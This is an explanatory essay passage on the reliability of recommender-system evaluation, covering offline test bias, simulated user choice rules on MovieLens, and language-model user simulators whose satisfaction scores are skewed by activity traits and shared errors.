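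Most academic studies test recommenders offline, by hiding part of each user's history and checking whether the recommender finds the hidden items. Tian and Ekstrand (2020), in *Estimating Error and Bias in Offline Evaluation Results*, used simulation to find out how often this test identifies the wrong recommender as the best. For each simulated user, they generated a complete list of items the user would like, then a much shorter list of items the user had consumed. They adjusted the simulation to resemble public data on films, music and video games. The recommenders they tested included an oracle with perfect information about every user's tastes and one that suggested the most popular items.

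The oracle can lose an offline test to a list of bestsellers, even though it should always win. Suppose a player would enjoy 500 games, and the hidden part of the player's history contains four popular ones. The oracle recommends 50 of the 500 at random. All 50 are good choices, but on average they include only 0.4 of the hidden four. A list of bestsellers might include two. The test counts the other games in both lists as failures because the player never bought them.

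In the simulation that best matched the video-game data, the test ranked the oracle above the popularity list in all 100 runs when it measured precision, the share of suggestions that matched a hidden item. It ranked the oracle higher in only 5% of runs when it measured recall, the share of hidden items found, and in none when it measured how high the first match appeared. In the best-matching simulations for films and music, the test almost always ranked the oracle higher. Tian and Ekstrand consider the video-game case the most realistic because nobody had removed inactive users and rare items from that data, though the simulation matched the data only loosely.

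The study's simulated users also never consume anything they don't like, so it measures errors from missing data and excludes, by design, errors from misreading behaviour. Any simulator is a model of users, and its response model may be wrong. If its programmers assume that people finish only what satisfies them, a recommender that maximises completions will have no regret in the simulation.

Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025), in *From Monolith to Mosaic*, checked some common assumptions about how people choose from recommendations against real user histories. They simulated two years of choices, in 24 monthly rounds, for 2,461 users of the MovieLens film site. They tried 14 rules for choosing from a list of ten recommendations, such as taking the top two, picking two at random or favouring the top of the list to varying degrees. Researchers normally apply one such rule to everybody, but with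 one typical recommender, no rule was the best fit for more than 25.8% of users.

That figure makes the problem look worse than the study's other results do. Several of the rules are nearly identical, so a rule can fit a user well without being the best fit. When the team gave each user the rule that suited them best, the similarity between simulated and real tastes in genre rose only from 0.873 to 0.878 with the recommender that benefited most. The team also chose each user's rule using the same two years of viewing, which favours the combined model.

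The measure of similarity is the larger concern. Choosing at random from random recommendations scored 0.840, partly because the real and simulated histories start with the same films. Every rule did badly on a stricter measure, with the simulated and real choices sharing a film in at most about 4% of rounds. A simulation can therefore get people's favourite genres roughly right while predicting their next choices very poorly.

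### Language models as users

Newer simulators use a language model to play the user. In *AlignUSER*, Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on records of real shoppers. The model first learned to predict which page would follow each action, then learned to explain why a shopper's action was better than three alternatives. The trained model predicted a shopper's exact next action 51% of the time, compared with 24% for the best earlier simulator. Its sessions averaged 5.1 pages, compared with 5.3 for humans.

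The team also replayed 55 past A/B tests from a food recommendation platform. An extended version of AlignUSER ranked the recommenders more accurately than the other simulators. But those tests measured engagement, as the number of pages people visited. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) also checks its simulated users' behavior against engagement in real tests of food recommendations. A simulator that predicts page visits perfectly could still be wrong about satisfaction, for the same reason that a completion model can be.

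AlignUSER's simulated users rate their satisfaction from 1 to 10. They gave random film recommendations an average of 2.60 and the best algorithm's recommendations 3.88. Bougie and colleagues present this as agreement with known trends but do not compare the scores with real users' ratings. They say that simulated users should complement human feedback, not replace it.

There is good reason to distrust such scores. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) changed the instructions of simulated low-activity users to make them highly active, but left their tastes the same. The change should have affected only how long they browsed. The table shows the satisfaction scores from one widely used simulator on film data.

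| | Half of the items suit the user | One item in ten suits the user |
|---|---|---|
| Low activity | 3.18 | 3.06 |
| High activity | 7.44 | 6.51 |

Making users more active roughly doubled their satisfaction, while making the recommendations much worse lowered it only a little. A platform that tested a poor recommender on active simulated users and a good one on inactive users would pick the poor one. If both were tested on the same users, the good one would still score higher, so the scores are still of some use for comparisons.

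Among real users of MovieLens, more active people gave lower ratings on average. Kim and colleagues interpret this as stricter taste. People may instead rate their favourite films first, so that those who rate hundreds also rate more mediocre ones. Neither explanation supports a simulator in which activity makes people so much happier. To fix this, the team tells the language model whether each page meets the user's usual standard before the model decides whether to continue. They report that this makes the scores more reliable.

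Trusting several language models where they agree has the same weakness as an ensemble, because the models can share errors. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six models answer 60 opinion-survey questions as people from 12 countries, and compared the results with real surveys. All six models shared 58% of the variance in error. However, the study covered survey respondents rather than users of a recommender.

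About two-thirds of the shared error was the same in every country, so that part cancelled when Zerhoudi compared countries. Simulated differences between countries were therefore more accurate than simulated levels, with an average error of 17 percentage points instead of 20. For the same reason, simulators should be better suited to comparing two recommenders than to forecasting satisfaction with one, but only if the simulator's error is the same for both. For example, a simulator that overrates cliffhangers will overrate whichever recommender shows more of them.

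Human answers helped much more than extra models would have. Zerhoudi measured the average error on each question in seven countries and subtracted it from the simulated answers in the other five, which lowered the error there from 19 points to 13. A platform could do the same by surveying real users about a sample of videos from each category and correcting the simulated scores for the rest. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verifiable User Simulation for Search and Recommendation Systems* that it is hard to tell why a simulated user made a particular choice in most of these simulators, which makes checks against real users' answers more important.
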